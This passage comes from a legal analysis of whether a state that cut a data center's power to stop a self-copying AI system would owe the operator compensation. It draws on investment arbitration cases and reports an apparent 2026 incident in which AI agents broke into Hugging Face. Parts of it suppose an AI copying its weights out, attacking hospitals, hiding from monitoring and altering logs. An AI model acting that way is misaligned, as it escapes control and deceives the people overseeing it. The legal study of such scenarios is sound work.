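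Logs would be the most direct evidence. They could show which accounts had started new processes, where data had gone, and whether files matching the system's weights had appeared on machines where nobody had put them. But a system that can hide from monitoring may have altered the logs, so a tribunal should give more weight to records kept on separate equipment. Cutting the power also erases the servers' working memory, which may contain the clearest traces of what the system was doing. State B could therefore destroy some of the evidence it needs to justify the shutdown, and the operator would argue that officials should have copied the memory first.

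Classified intelligence might be better evidence than the logs, but it is harder to use. Arbitrators can't force a government to hand it over, but they can assume that a withheld document would not have helped the government's case, at least if the treaty gives the state no right to keep its secrets. The two sides might agree to let a security-cleared expert read the material and report on it. A minister's bare statement that the intelligence was alarming would carry little weight under a clause that lets the tribunal decide whether the state's action was necessary.

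An independent investigation would be more convincing than evidence from either side, but it takes time. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about three days, and Hugging Face disclosed it later that week. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until July 20, about a week after the break-in ended. Detailed reports by OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, followed on August 26.

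If those agents had been running in a data center in state B, officials could have had evidence of an attack in progress on the second day, but little proof that AI agents were behind it. On July 21 they could have known about the agents, but the attack had stopped, so they would have had to show that another one was close. By the end of August they would have had thorough independent reports but perhaps no emergency, and a government that waited for evidence this good would usually be too late to use it.

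The tribunal should judge officials by what they knew at the time. This rule protects a government that acted on good evidence and later turned out to be wrong, but it can hurt one that correctly guessed there was a danger. On the court's wording, the peril has to be established at the relevant time, so an investigation published in August might not justify an order given in July on a rumor. A tribunal might still be reluctant to make a state pay for stopping a real danger, and could perhaps use the later report to confirm the weak earlier evidence. A dated note of what officials had seen, who had advised them and what they still didn't know would avoid most of this difficulty.

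A shutdown that lasts months must be justified at more than one point in time. If officials have learned more by day 30, the evidence that justified cutting the power on day one is not enough on its own to justify keeping it off.

### Could officials have done less?

The operator's lawyers would probably focus mainly on the alternatives. Unlike gas tariffs, data centers are divided into parts, so the operator could point to several smaller measures. The table gives rough costs for the hypothetical data center over the first 45days, assuming it has four equal halls and loses income in proportion to lost capacity.

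| Measure | Operator's loss over 45 days | When the measure would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one customer that brings in a tenth of the income | $5 million | The system has spread beyond that customer's servers |
| Close one hall | $12 million | It has reached the other halls |
| Halve the computing power | $25 million | It needs little computing power to copy itself |
| Disconnect the whole site from outside networks | $49 million | Officials miss a connection, or copies have already left |
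| Cut the power without warning | $349 million | Copies have already left |

Suspending the customer would be the obvious choice if the system had stayed where its developer put it. In state B it was copying itself across the servers, so officials could reasonably doubt that it was still confined to one account or one hall. Reducing the computing power would slow a system doing heavy calculations, such as training a new version of itself, but would do less against one that only needed to send its weights elsewhere.

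Disconnecting the site from the network is a much stronger alternative. It would have contained the AI system, and engineers could then have taken an hour to shut the servers down properly, saving the $300 million of hardware. The site would have earned almost nothing while offline, but the operator would still have been far better off.

State B would reply that there was no time. If the system's weights take up one terabyte (8,000 gigabits) and the data center has 100 gigabits per second of spare bandwidth, a full copy can leave in 80 seconds, and 45 copies can leave in an hour. An orderly shutdown with the network still connected would therefore be a considerable risk. Once the network is disconnected, the extra hour adds very little risk, so the dispute depends on whether officials could have disconnected it quickly and known that they had succeeded.

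A large site may have cables from several telecom companies, private links to its customers and a separate maintenance network. Officials arriving during an emergency might not know where they all were, but they could be sure that a server without power wasn't sending anything. The operator has a good answer, because data centers have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running when the grid supply is cut. To stop the backup power as well, somebody must have been inside the building or had the staff's cooperation, and the operator would ask why the same people couldn't have unplugged the network. The state might reply that they found the emergency power switch in two minutes and would have needed an hour to trace the cables, and that difference could decide the case.

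Under customary necessity, the operator could again rely on the Danube case. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary could have regularly dumped gravel into the river to replace what the water carried away, and treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. It didn't matter that these methods were more expensive. State B would distinguish the case on the ground that Hungary had years to choose, while State B's officials had to decide within two minutes. If officials couldn't have identified a safer method in time, I don't think a tribunal should count it as available, but Article 25 doesn't say so expressly.

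A tribunal applying the more lenient test from Continental would ask whether disconnecting the site was reasonably available and would have protected state B as well as cutting the power did. State B could cite the asbestos case, in which Canada had suggested that France allow asbestos under controlled conditions. The Appellate Body rejected this because France wanted to end the risk, and controlled use would have left some of it in place. State B could likewise argue that it wanted no chance of the AI system escaping, and that disconnecting the site would have left one if someone had overlooked a cable.

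Officials who had been preparing for months would also find the speed argument harder to use. A state that had listed every network connection in advance, or had a law with graduated orders like the US bill, would need a reason for skipping the smaller steps. An unprepared state could truthfully say it didn't know of any smaller steps, which gives careless governments a slightly better defense than careful ones. The condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency can partly correct this.

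### What if copies are running elsewhere?

The operator might argue that the shutdown was pointless. If copies of the system were already running in five other countries, closing one site in state B wouldn't get rid of it. The British government made a similar argument when it opposed the shutdown clause in the House of Lords, and an operator with a data center in London would quote it.

Climate policy has the same problem. Kapasi points out that even China, which produced 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, couldn't stop climate change by cutting only its own emissions. A tribunal could therefore say that a national limit on fossil fuels doesn't protect anyone. Kapasi answers that the link is at least plausible, since the Paris Agreement depends on each country cutting its own emissions and encouraging others to do so. This should satisfy a self-judging clause, which requires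 only a plausible link, but probably not customary necessity.

The comparison only partly helps state B. Each ton of emissions that a country avoids makes the problem slightly smaller. Switching off some copies of an AI system may not reduce the danger in the same way, because one surviving copy might be able to recreate the others. Also, no agreement like the Paris Agreement commits other countries to switching off their copies.

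State B should therefore describe its aim more modestly, as stopping the copies on this site from attacking its hospitals and denying those copies the use of $2 billion worth of computing equipment. It couldn't eliminate the system worldwide. If the local copies were doing the damage, closing the site gave the hospitals some protection whatever happened abroad. If the attacks were coming from overseas and the copies in State B were idle, the operator's argument would be much stronger. The Continental test, under which a tribunal considers how much a measure contributed to its aim, suits this question better than Article 25 does, because it is awkward to call a measure the only way to safeguard an interest that remains in danger afterwards, even if the measure made a real contribution.

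State B's aim would also look insincere if officials let a domestic data center keep running the same system. American investors are making a similar complaint in Ruby River Capital v. Canada, a pending case about a gas project in Quebec. They say the authorities' concerns about emissions and whales were a pretext, because the authorities had approved other projects with the same effects.

### Did state B help to cause the emergency?

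Governments compete for data centers, so State B may have offered the operator cheap land, a tax break and a fast permit. The operator would argue that a state that invited the project can't complain about its consequences.

Hungary lost on this condition too. It had signed the 1977 treaty after extensive scientific studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, then began to suspend it three months later. The court concluded that even if a state of necessity existed, Hungary had helped, "by act or omission", to bring it about. A government that subsidized a data center and shut it down months later might face the same objection.

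I doubt that inviting the project would be enough alone. The court applied a 1980 draft of the rule, and the 2001 version requires a contribution to be substantial. A data center is also a fairly ordinary facility that can host hospital records as well as dangerous AI systems. The operator's argument would be stronger if state B had waived a safety inspection to win the investment, and stronger still if a government agency had been the customer running the system.

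Failing to regulate a known risk is harder to judge. By late 2026, no government could plausibly claim to be unaware of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. But an omission matters only if acting would have made a difference, so the operator would have to identify a rule that state B could realistically have adopted and explain how it would have prevented the emergency.

I find a narrower argument more persuasive. One test in Article 25 is whether the state contributed to the "situation of necessity", which includes the lack of other options as well as the danger. Suppose state B had considered requiring operators to install shutdown equipment, as the British clauses would have done, but dropped the idea to save money. In the emergency, officials would then have been able only to cut the power. State B would not have caused the system to spread, but it would have helped make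 the destructive method the only option. It could reply that the operator had been free to install the equipment anyway.

Under a clause like Article XI, state B's contribution would matter only if the tribunal followed El Paso.

### When does the excuse run out?

In the Danube case, the court also said that a state's treaty duties revive as soon as the necessity ends. State B therefore needs a way to tell when it has ended. This was simpler for Argentina, whose officials could look at bank deposits and unemployment. An AI system may leave a dormant copy on a backup drive, and engineers can search for weeks without being certain they have found everything.

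A tribunal is unlikely to demand certainty, but it would probably expect officials to keep investigating. They should be able to say which checks a server had to pass before it could go back into use, and why each further week of shutdown was needed. They should also reopen the site in stages if they can. If they had begun checking the halls on day 45, cleared one every five days, and let each restart as it passed, the operator would have lost about $14 million after day 45 instead of $82 million. A government that kept the whole site shut until the last hard drive was clean would have to explain why it had not reopened the three halls that were already clean.

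The pandemic is the obvious recent comparison, since governments closed businesses for months over a danger they only partly understood. No tribunal appears to have published an award deciding whether pandemic closures met the conditions of customary necessity or a security clause. ADP and Vinci v. Chile looked likely to produce one. The two French companies owned 85% of the consortium that runs Santiago's airport, and in January 2021 they told Chile's president that they intended to go to ICSID, according to IISD's *French consortium kicks off an ICSID claim against Chile* (2021). UNCTAD's *ADP and Vinci Airports v. Chile* describes their complaint that the government had refused to renegotiate the concession or compensate the consortium for its losses.

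The case ended in a settlement, which Chile made official in early 2026. Separately from the treaty claim, the airport company had gone to an arbitral commission in Chile under its concession contract. Diario Financiero's *El final feliz ya es oficial* reports that the commission found that the pandemic had upset the balance of the contract and that the public works ministry had to restore it by changing the terms. La Tercera's *MOP y Nuevo Pudahuel ponen fin al conflicto surgido tras la pandemia* reports that the company's concession was extended by three years, until September 2038, and that its shareholders agreed to withdraw the ICSID claim.

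Other pandemic claims in Chile show how much can depend on the contract. Riquelme, in *Covid-19 y concesiones aeroportuarias*, compares the Santiago ruling with one about a smaller airport in Atacama. The Atacama commission accepted that nobody could have planned for the pandemic, but it refused any remedy because the concession was almost over and had done better than expected overall. In May 2026, the Santiago company lost a second case, in which it sought about $50 million for the extra cost of building a terminal under health restrictions. A former ministry litigator explained in Diario Financiero's *Concesionaria del Aeropuerto de Santiago pierde demanda contra el MOP por sobrecostos* that the contract had put construction risks on the company.

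These rulings applied Chilean contract law and would not bind an investment tribunal. State B might still borrow the reasoning from Atacama and argue that 120 lost days are a small part of a data center's fifteen-year life. That argument concerns how much harm the shutdown did and wouldn't show that it was necessary. The airport cases also differ in that much of the airport's loss came from passengers who stayed at home, while the data center lost its income because officials switched it off.

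### Three kinds of shutdown

The answer depends heavily on both the facts and the treaty's wording, so the comparison below covers both. In the first situation, officials see the system copying itself across the operator's servers, as they did in state B. In the second, the system's developer tells officials that the developer has found signs of an escape plan and expects an attempt within days, but nothing has happened yet. In the third, after an incident abroad, the government closes every large data center in the country for a month to check them, with no particular reason to suspect this operator's.

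The percentages are rough guesses at the chance that the defense would cover the first weeks of a sudden power cut. They assume that the operator has proved a breach, that the state treated domestic and foreign sites alike, and that the state did not contribute substantially to the danger. If officials had disconnected the site from outside networks instead of cutting its power, the first two figures in the custom column would be much higher.

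| | Custom only | A clause like Article XI | A self-judging clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed spread | 40%. The danger was real and close, but the state loses if disconnecting the site would have worked. | 75%. The tribunal would probably allow for haste and ask only about reasonable alternatives. | 95%. It would be very hard to show that officials didn't believe the danger was real. |
| Credible warning | 10%. The danger might count as imminent, but officials had days to find a milder measure. | 40%. The warning might justify disconnecting or searching the site, but ruining the hardware looks excessive. | 85%. The developer's warning makes the officials' belief plausible even if they overreacted. |
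| Nationwide precaution | Under 5%. Nobody had established a danger at this site, which is close to how Hungary lost. | 15%. Slovakia failed under the same wording, and the government could have checked the sites while they were running. | 65%. The link to security is plausible, but some clauses also require an emergency in international relations. |

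## If the defense succeeds, does the operator still get paid?

A state that proves necessity under customary international law may still have to pay the owner. The International Law Commission addressed compensation in Article 27 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, but deliberately didn't settle the circumstances in which a state owes it. Tribunals have since given conflicting answers, and in state B's case the difference could be worth more than $300 million.

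### What Article 27 leaves open

Under Article 27, a plea of necessity doesn't affect the state's duty to comply with its obligation again "if and to the extent that" the emergency no longer exists. It also doesn't affect "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act in question".

The words "to the extent" cover an emergency that fades gradually. A state that can safely keep part of its promise must keep that part, even if the rest has to wait. State B might therefore have to do more than turn the power back on. If officials had canceled the grid contract or the operating permit, they would have to restore it or pay for the continuing loss.

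The LG&E tribunal held that once the emergency ended in April 2003, Argentina had to restore its gas tariff scheme or compensate the investors. Argentina did neither. The tribunal thought that ordering the government to change its laws would interfere too much with Argentina's sovereignty, so it awarded money instead. A government may also be unable to resume performance even if it wants to. Martinez, in *Understanding the Debate Over Necessity*, reports that Argentine court injunctions blocked a return to investor-friendly gas tariffs even though the government had tried to renegotiate them. Such injunctions would not excuse the state, because it is also responsible for its courts.

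The commission thought situations varied too much for a general rule on compensation. It expected a state that invoked necessity to agree on a sum with any other state its act had harmed. It kept the possibility of payment open because a state could otherwise protect its own interests and leave an innocent country to bear the loss. In the Danube case, Hungary had accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its treaty partner.

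However, the commission was thinking about governments, and Article 27 doesn't settle whether a company can rely on it. State B could argue that only the operator's home state may ask for this kind of payment. "Material loss" is also narrower than the "damage" a state normally pays for, so state B might accept that the term covers ruined servers but deny that it covers lost income.

### Who bears the losses from the emergency?

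In CMS, Argentina argued that necessity would excuse its measures and "would rule out compensation", according to Trans-Lex's *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic*, which reproduces parts of the award. ASIL reports that the tribunal disagreed. It treated Article 27 as "the appropriate rule of international law on this issue" and took it to mean that a successful plea would not remove the duty to compensate. Argentina had already lost on necessity, so this conclusion didn't affect the result. The Enron and Sempra tribunals took much the same view, and added that a tribunal should set the sum if the two sides couldn't agree.

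The LG&E tribunal held that investors must bear the losses from the emergency period, noting that Article 27 doesn't specify whether a state has to pay for them. Its reasoning on Article 27 is no better than that of the CMS tribunal, which sided with the investor on this point. Both tribunals drew an answer from an article that leaves the question open.

The CMS annulment committee pointed out that Article 27 only reserves the question of compensation. It also explained that the article doesn't matter while a security clause applies, because a covered measure is not a breach and the state therefore owes nothing under the treaty. Alvarez-Jiménez (2012), in *The Interpretation of Necessity Clauses in Bilateral Investment Treaties*, draws the same conclusion from this decision and the later one in Sempra.

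The committee's reasoning is the most convincing of the three, but it answers the question only for treaties with a security clause. If state B's treaty has no such clause and the state proves customary necessity, the breach is excused, but the operator can still claim compensation for it. An operator that expects the state to prove an emergency would therefore much prefer that the defense rest on customary necessity than on a security clause.

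### Should one owner pay for everyone's safety?

Two American cases show why people disagree about this. In 1849 a San Francisco official had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owners sued, partly for goods they could have saved if they'd had more time. In Surocco v. Geary (1853), the California Supreme Court held that the official owed them nothing. In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but still made the shipowner pay $500 because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense.

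An operator would compare state B to the shipowner, because one company lost $300 million of servers so that the public could keep its hospitals running. This argument is stronger for a data center than it was for the gas companies, because Argentina could say that the whole country was suffering. In its application to annul the CMS award, it argued that converting every domestic contract into pesos made all participants in the economy "share the necessary burdens collectively". The burden was less evenly shared than that suggests. The CMS tribunal noted that Argentina had let gas producers raise their prices gradually, while gas transporters and distributors were still waiting. But Argentina's measures did reach most of the economy, unlike the shutdown of a single site.

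State B would answer that investors accept the risk of crises and earn more for taking it. Argentina argued something similar in LG&E, saying that a premium in the gas tariffs had already compensated the company for country risk. The tribunal replied that a borrower who pays high interest because it is risky doesn't gain a right to default. That answer is good for ordinary breaches but weaker for a rare catastrophe, and the same tribunal did leave the investors with their losses from the emergency months.

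Alvarez-Jiménez thinks making investors bear the whole cost of a crisis would eventually hurt states. Investors would demand higher returns in advance, including in countries that never have a crisis, and governments would pay people who had lost nothing. He would normally excuse the state during the emergency but allow some indemnity in certain cases. His argument assumes that investors study security clauses closely enough to price them. Large data-center groups and their lenders might, but many investors probably don't.

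The source of the danger also matters. The house in San Francisco stood in the fire's path, while the AI system in state B was running on the operator's own servers. After the Torrey Canyon spill, Britain and France claimed money from the ship's owners, who settled for £3 million. An operator that had rented servers to a reputable customer is more like the San Francisco homeowners, but it chose the customer and could have required that customer to cover such losses. If the operator had ignored warnings about the system, it would have little ground for asking the public to pay.

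### How LG&E's losses became $57.4 million

The LG&E tribunal set damages in July 2007, nine months after it accepted Argentina's necessity defense. LG&E's experts valued the company's shares in three gas distributors at $268 million in August 2000 and $20 million in October 2002. LG&E asked for the difference, $248 million, or for the full $268 million if the tribunal found an expropriation.

The tribunal rejected both figures. LG&E still owned its shares, and their value had recovered since the worst of the crisis. A fall in the share price would have been a usable measure if LG&E had sold at the bottom, as some other foreign investors did. The tribunal counted lost dividends instead. The award, published by ICSID, gives these figures:

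1. The three distributors would have paid about $477 million in dividends between August 18, 2000, and February 28, 2005, if Argentina had kept its tariff promises.
2. They actually paid about $150 million, which left a shortfall of about $327 million.
3. LG&E's share of that shortfall was $79.7 million.
4. The tribunal subtracted $28.8 million for the emergency, which left $50.9 million.
5. Interest at the low rate on US Treasury bills added $6.5 million, for a total of $57.4 million.

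The emergency accounted for about 31% of the period and 36% of the loss. Argentina didn't have to make up that $28.8 million after the emergency ended. This is a little surprising, because the gas companies' 2000 agreements with the government had treated frozen tariff increases as money to be recovered later with interest, so the tribunal could have read the necessity plea as excusing only a delay in payment.

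LG&E also wanted $174 million for dividends it expected to lose from 2008 to 2027. The tribunal considered this too speculative. It also worried about compensating LG&E twice, since the company would keep its shares and go on receiving dividends. The tribunal counted losses only up to February 2005 because Argentina had had no chance to test later evidence. LG&E complained that it would have to keep suing for as long as Argentina kept breaking its promises. The tribunal saw some merit in this but replied that the company had chosen to stay. It later refused LG&E's request to add the losses after February 2005.

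The CMS tribunal had measured the fall in the value of the investor's shares, which is largely why its award was so much higher. According to IISD, it also gave Argentina a year to buy those shares for another $2.1 million. That option dealt with the double-payment problem differently, by letting the state acquire what was left of the investment.

State B would prefer the LG&E method. Its operator still owns the data center, so a lower valuation on day 120 would not count as a loss, although a sale at a depressed price might. Excluding losses that occur during the emergency works reasonably well for daily income. It is much harsher when hardware is destroyed, because the whole $300 million was lost on the first day and would be excluded.

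### What if the operator was careless?

Under Article 39 of the commission's articles, a tribunal must take account of an injured party's negligence if it contributed to the loss. Three awards indicate the percentage by which a tribunal might reduce compensation.

In MTD v. Chile (2004), the Malaysian developer MTD planned a new town near Santiago. A Chilean committee approved the investment, but the land was zoned for farming and the government refused to rezone it. The tribunal found that Chile had treated MTD unfairly by approving a project that went against its own planning policy. But MTD had paid for the land without properly checking whether it could build there, so the tribunal made it bear 50% of the loss.

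The tribunal in Occidental v. Ecuador cut the oil company's damages by 25% because the company had made an unapproved transfer. In 2014, the tribunal in the Yukos arbitrations against Russia made the same percentage reduction. It held that Russia had used tax bills and a rigged auction to destroy the oil company Yukos, but that Yukos was partly at fault because it had abused low-tax regions. The reduction came to more than $16 billion and still left Yukos's shareholders with an award of about $50 billion.

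Tribunals have no formula for setting these percentages. The committee that reviewed the MTD award accepted that the two sides' faults were hard to compare and allowed the tribunal discretion to estimate. An operator therefore can't predict whether ignoring a week of security alerts will cost it a tenth of its claim or half.

A tribunal can at least ask which losses the carelessness affected. An operator that ignored alerts may have helped the AI system spread and so contributed to the sudden power cut, but it did not make officials keep the power off for 75 days after the danger had passed. If the tribunal applied a 25% reduction only to the hardware and the first 45 days of lost income, state B would owe $344.2 million. Applying the reduction to all losses would lower this to $323.6 million.

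If state B's defense covered the first 45 days, the operator's carelessness before the shutdown would matter much less. State B would then owe compensation only for later losses, and the earlier carelessness would be a poor reason to reduce it. State B would need to prove a different kind of fault, such as the operator delaying the safety checks.

### What state B would owe

In the hypothetical shutdown, the operator lost $300 million in hardware and $131.5 million in income. The income figure already excludes running costs, so state B can't deduct the operator's electricity savings again. These figures don't include interest or the loss of customers.

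| Approach | Assumption | State B owes |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | The whole shutdown broke the treaty and no defense applies | $431.5 million |
| CMS tribunal | Customary necessity excuses the first 45 days, but state B must compensate for all losses | $431.5 million |
| Narrow reading of "material loss" | As above, but compensation for the first 45 days covers only hardware | $382.2 million |
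| 25% fault reduction | No defense applies, and the operator's negligence contributed to every loss | $323.6 million |
| 60% security share | The tribunal attributes 60% of every loss to security, borrowing the split in CC/Devas | $172.6 million |
| LG&E tribunal | The defense covers the first 45 days, including the hardware | $82.2 million |

On the CMS tribunal's approach, proving a genuine emergency would spare state B some of the blame but would not reduce what it owes. On the LG&E approach, the same proof would save it $349.3 million. The CMS annulment committee's reasoning would also reduce the amount owed to $82.2 million if the treaty had a security clause that covered the first 45 days, and to nothing if the clause covered all 120 days.

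The 60% figure is the hardest to justify because a single power cut ruined all the hardware at once. A tribunal that thought officials had mixed motives only after day 45 would do better to leave the hardware out of the split.

### Valuing chips that age quickly

Under the commission's general rule, compensation covers financial losses, including any lost profits the claimant can establish. The rule gives little guidance on valuing two-year-old servers. According to a commission paper on compensation that the United Nations published in 2024, some critics wanted the 2001 articles to go further.

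Suppose the operator had paid $500 million for the ruined servers two years before the shutdown and expected them to last five years. If they lost value evenly, they were worth $300 million when officials cut the power. By the time a tribunal issued its award, perhaps four years later, they would have been worth nothing even without the shutdown. The operator would therefore insist on valuing them immediately before the shutdown, which is the usual starting point for destroyed property. In ADC v. Hungary (2006), a case over airport terminals, the tribunal instead used the date of its award because the investment had gained value in the meantime, but an owner of AI chips would almost never want that date.

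Replacement cost could be lower than $300 million. If newer servers could do the same work for $200 million, state B would argue that $200 million puts the operator back where it was. The operator might reply that it had to wait a year for delivery, or that used servers like its own were selling for more. Old chips can hold their price well when chips are scarce, so a tribunal should look at actual sales before it relies on an accounting schedule.

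An operator could also be paid twice for some of the same use if it receives the servers' full $300 million value and all the income for the 120 days. That value, measured on the first day, already included what the servers would earn over the next three years. If they had kept running, 120 days of aging would have reduced it by about $33 million. A careful tribunal might therefore reduce full liability from $431.5 million to about $398.6 million.

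The operator might also claim that its undamaged chips aged while they sat idle. But they would have aged in use as well, and compensation for lost income already covers that time. The claim would be stronger if the shutdown had lasted longer or if the operator had not been compensated for lost income. Chips with three years of useful life left would lose half of it in an eighteen-month shutdown, and reopening the building would not restore it.

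If state B had taken the data center permanently, the starting point for compensation would be its $2 billion market value. An expert who projected earnings of $400 million a year for fifteen years would badly overstate that value, because the operator would have to buy new chips several times to keep earning that much.

### Can the operator collect?

Most states pay in the end. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards through 2021 that found states had complied or settled in roughly 90% of damages cases with a known outcome. Hungary promptly paid $76.2 million after losing the ADC case, and the Czech Republic paid $355 million to the investor CME, although the sum reportedly strained its budget. The 90% figure somewhat overstates compliance because it leaves out cases with an unknown outcome and counts settlements, in which an investor may accept much less than the tribunal awarded.

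Argentina shows how that can happen. It resisted paying CMS for years, and CMS sold its award to an affiliate of Bank of America. In 2012 the United States suspended trade preferences for Argentina, partly over unpaid awards. In 2013 Argentina settled five awards, including the CMS award, mostly with government bonds and at a discount of about a quarter. LG&E's award was still in annulment proceedings, which the parties had agreed to suspend in August 2011, according to Martinez.

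Some governments refuse to pay. Quinn Emanuel reports that Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman with an award against Russia, spent more than a decade looking for Russian property that courts would let him seize, and recovered only part of what he was owed. An operator with an award against state B would look for state B's commercial property abroad, such as rental buildings or the assets of a state trading business.

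State B is probably a better debtor than Argentina was, because an AI emergency at one data center needn't bankrupt the country. But the operator could still wait a long time for an award. In August 2025 ICSID published an award of more than $730 million to an American owner of Argentine power plants, on a 23-year-old claim. The tribunal had rejected Argentina's economic-crisis defense, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Awards $730M To Investor, Rejects Argentina's Economic Crisis Defense* (2025). A large technology group could finance a dispute of that length, but a smaller operator with loans secured on its chips might have to settle early or sell its claim at a discount.

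## Would the threat of claims stop a government from acting?

When state B cut the power, it couldn't have known whether it would owe the operator $431.5 million, $82.2 million or nothing. Critics of investment treaties say such uncertainty makes governments delay or weaken measures that protect the public, an effect they call regulatory chill. Defenders reply that investors bring claims years later and ask for money, so a government that needs to act can do so and contest the claims afterwards.

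### What the two sides say

Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe argue in *ISDS vs. the Climate* that an investor often gets its way just by threatening a claim. (ISDS, or investor–state dispute settlement, is another name for investor–state arbitration.) Tienhaara's *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (2017) is a scholarly version of this argument, applied to climate policy. According to TRT World's *Countries risk 'paying polluters' billions to regulate for climate*, David Boyd, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, said in 2023 that Denmark, France and New Zealand had backed off from stricter rules on fossil-fuel exploration because they feared claims.

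It is hard to tell whether the threat of a claim changed a government's decision. In 2017 the Canadian oil company Vermilion warned France that a draft law against renewing drilling permits would break the Energy Charter Treaty, and the final law allowed renewals until 2040. But the French government's own legal advisers were also concerned about the bill's effect on property rights, so the threat may not be why the bill changed.

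Critics also point to the sums investors demand, which campaigners put at $1.177 trillion across 987 disclosed cases up to 2025, according to Common Dreams' *As Fossil Fuel ISDS Claims Hit $443 Billion*. Investors win far less than they demand, though. *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms* (Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, 2026), a French central bank bulletin, puts total awards from 1987 to 2023 at about $113 billion. More than a third of that was awarded in one of the Yukos cases, and Russia hasn't paid it.

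Defenders of investment treaties can point out that Philip Morris lost its claims against both Uruguay and Australia. In *Philip Morris vs. tobacco control*, Voon and Mitchell (2016) take the defeats as a sign that treaties leave governments room to protect health, though they think some uncertainty remains. Defenders add that the risk of a claim discourages officials from using safety as a pretext for helping local companies.

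An investor can win more than money by settling a claim. In 1997 Canada banned trade in a gasoline additive called MMT, and the American manufacturer, Ethyl, brought a claim. Canada settled the next year by lifting the ban and paying about $13 million. It had also just lost a domestic case over the ban, and scientists disagreed about whether MMT was harmful, so defenders of the treaty could say it had helped to stop a bad measure.

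Some deterrence is probably useful. If state B never had to pay for ruined servers, its officials would have less reason to spend ten minutes looking for network cables to disconnect instead. But a state that has to pay all the compensation may become too cautious, because most of the benefit goes to others. It earns nothing when a hospital stays open, and the neighboring countries that the AI system might have attacked next don't contribute.

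### What researchers have found

Researchers have difficulty counting rules that governments never adopted. A government may hold back before any investor threatens a claim, after one does, or after seeing another country sued. Iberrakene and colleagues explain that researchers mostly rely on case studies when no claim exists. Once an investor files a claim, they can compare what governments did before and after.

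The best statistical evidence concerns tobacco. Carolina Moehlecke found, according to Iberrakene and colleagues, that the Philip Morris cases against Uruguay and Australia slowed similar rules in other countries, with longer delays in developing countries. According to PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, the disputes delayed two specific anti-smoking measures but had far less effect on regulation than critics had assumed. New Zealand is a well-known example of such a delay. Its government said in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging, and it introduced its own version in 2018.

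Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023) found in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* that states had abandoned nearly 24% of the regulations that private investors had challenged in arbitration. States therefore sometimes drop rules that investors challenge, but the figure does not show how many they would have dropped without a claim. Some of the rules may also have been worth dropping. As the title suggests, a government may worry as much about its place in international supply chains as about an arbitration award against it.

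Interviews can reveal pressure that never becomes public. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* describes a study that used interviews with 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario, to examine whether treaty risk had changed how officials vet new rules. Such interviews can show that lawyers now check proposals for treaty risk, but interviews mainly from one province can't establish how often this happens elsewhere or how many proposals it stops. Other research on Canada found little consistent evidence that investor claims had weakened health, safety and environmental rules.

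The evidence therefore suggests that the threat of claims has a real but limited effect, mostly on rules that can wait. All of these studies concern governments that had months or years to decide. None examines an emergency order such as a power cut, where a two-hour delay is very different from a two-year delay to a cigarette warning.

### Germany's nuclear exit

The closest case involving a shutdown for safety reasons is Vattenfall v. Germany. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors by an average of twelve years. Within days of the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, it ordered its oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer parliament permanently closed eight reactors and required the rest to close by 2022.

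Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, operated and partly owned two of the eight, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel. In 2012 it brought a claim at ICSID under the Energy Charter Treaty. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* puts the claim at €4.7 billion and lists allegations including indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination.

The companies also went to Germany's Constitutional Court, which in 2016 accepted the nuclear exit but required compensation for some of the losses. According to Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, the court twice confirmed discrimination against Vattenfall, because its competitors could use their remaining production rights in their own plants and it couldn't. Parliament passed a compensation law, but in September 2020 the court ruled that the law was inadequate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that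 the law would have left the companies without exact sums until 2023.

In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, about 30% of its treaty claim, and the German company RWE received €880 million. The companies dropped their cases. Lexis Legal News (2021) reports that the tribunal ended the arbitration on November 9, so it never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

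Vattenfall's claim seems to have cost Germany money without deterring it. The reactors stayed shut during nine years of arbitration. When the government announced the settlement, it said the deal had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out" (Amelang, 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). Germany's last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

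The treaty was not the only reason Germany paid. RWE couldn't bring a treaty claim against its own country, but it still got €880 million because the German constitution protected it. The treaty may have increased Vattenfall's share. A senior environment official defended the price partly by noting that it was much lower than the sum at stake in the arbitration.

An earlier dispute between Vattenfall and Germany ended differently. In 2009 Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion over the conditions Hamburg had put on water use at a new coal plant. The parties settled, and the plant got a less demanding permit. Germany could relax a water permit fairly quietly, but reopening old reactors after Fukushima would have been politically very difficult. Similarly, a government would probably be less willing to reverse an AI shutdown while people were frightened than after they had stopped paying attention.

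Germany is also rich enough to have a €4.7 billion claim pending against it for nine years. According to Iberrakene and colleagues, the average award was $285 million against developing or emerging economies, even excluding the largest Yukos award, and $113 million against advanced ones.

### A decision made within hours

Suppose officials in state B again put the chance of losing the region's hospital records at one in ten. If they were certain to owe the operator $431.5 million, a shutdown would save the state money on average only if losing the records would cost more than about $4.3 billion. Investors won outright in about 30% of cases against advanced economies. At that rate, the expected payment is about $131 million and the threshold falls to $1.3 billion. These figures leave out deaths, which most ministers would care about far more than an award that a later government might have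 to pay.

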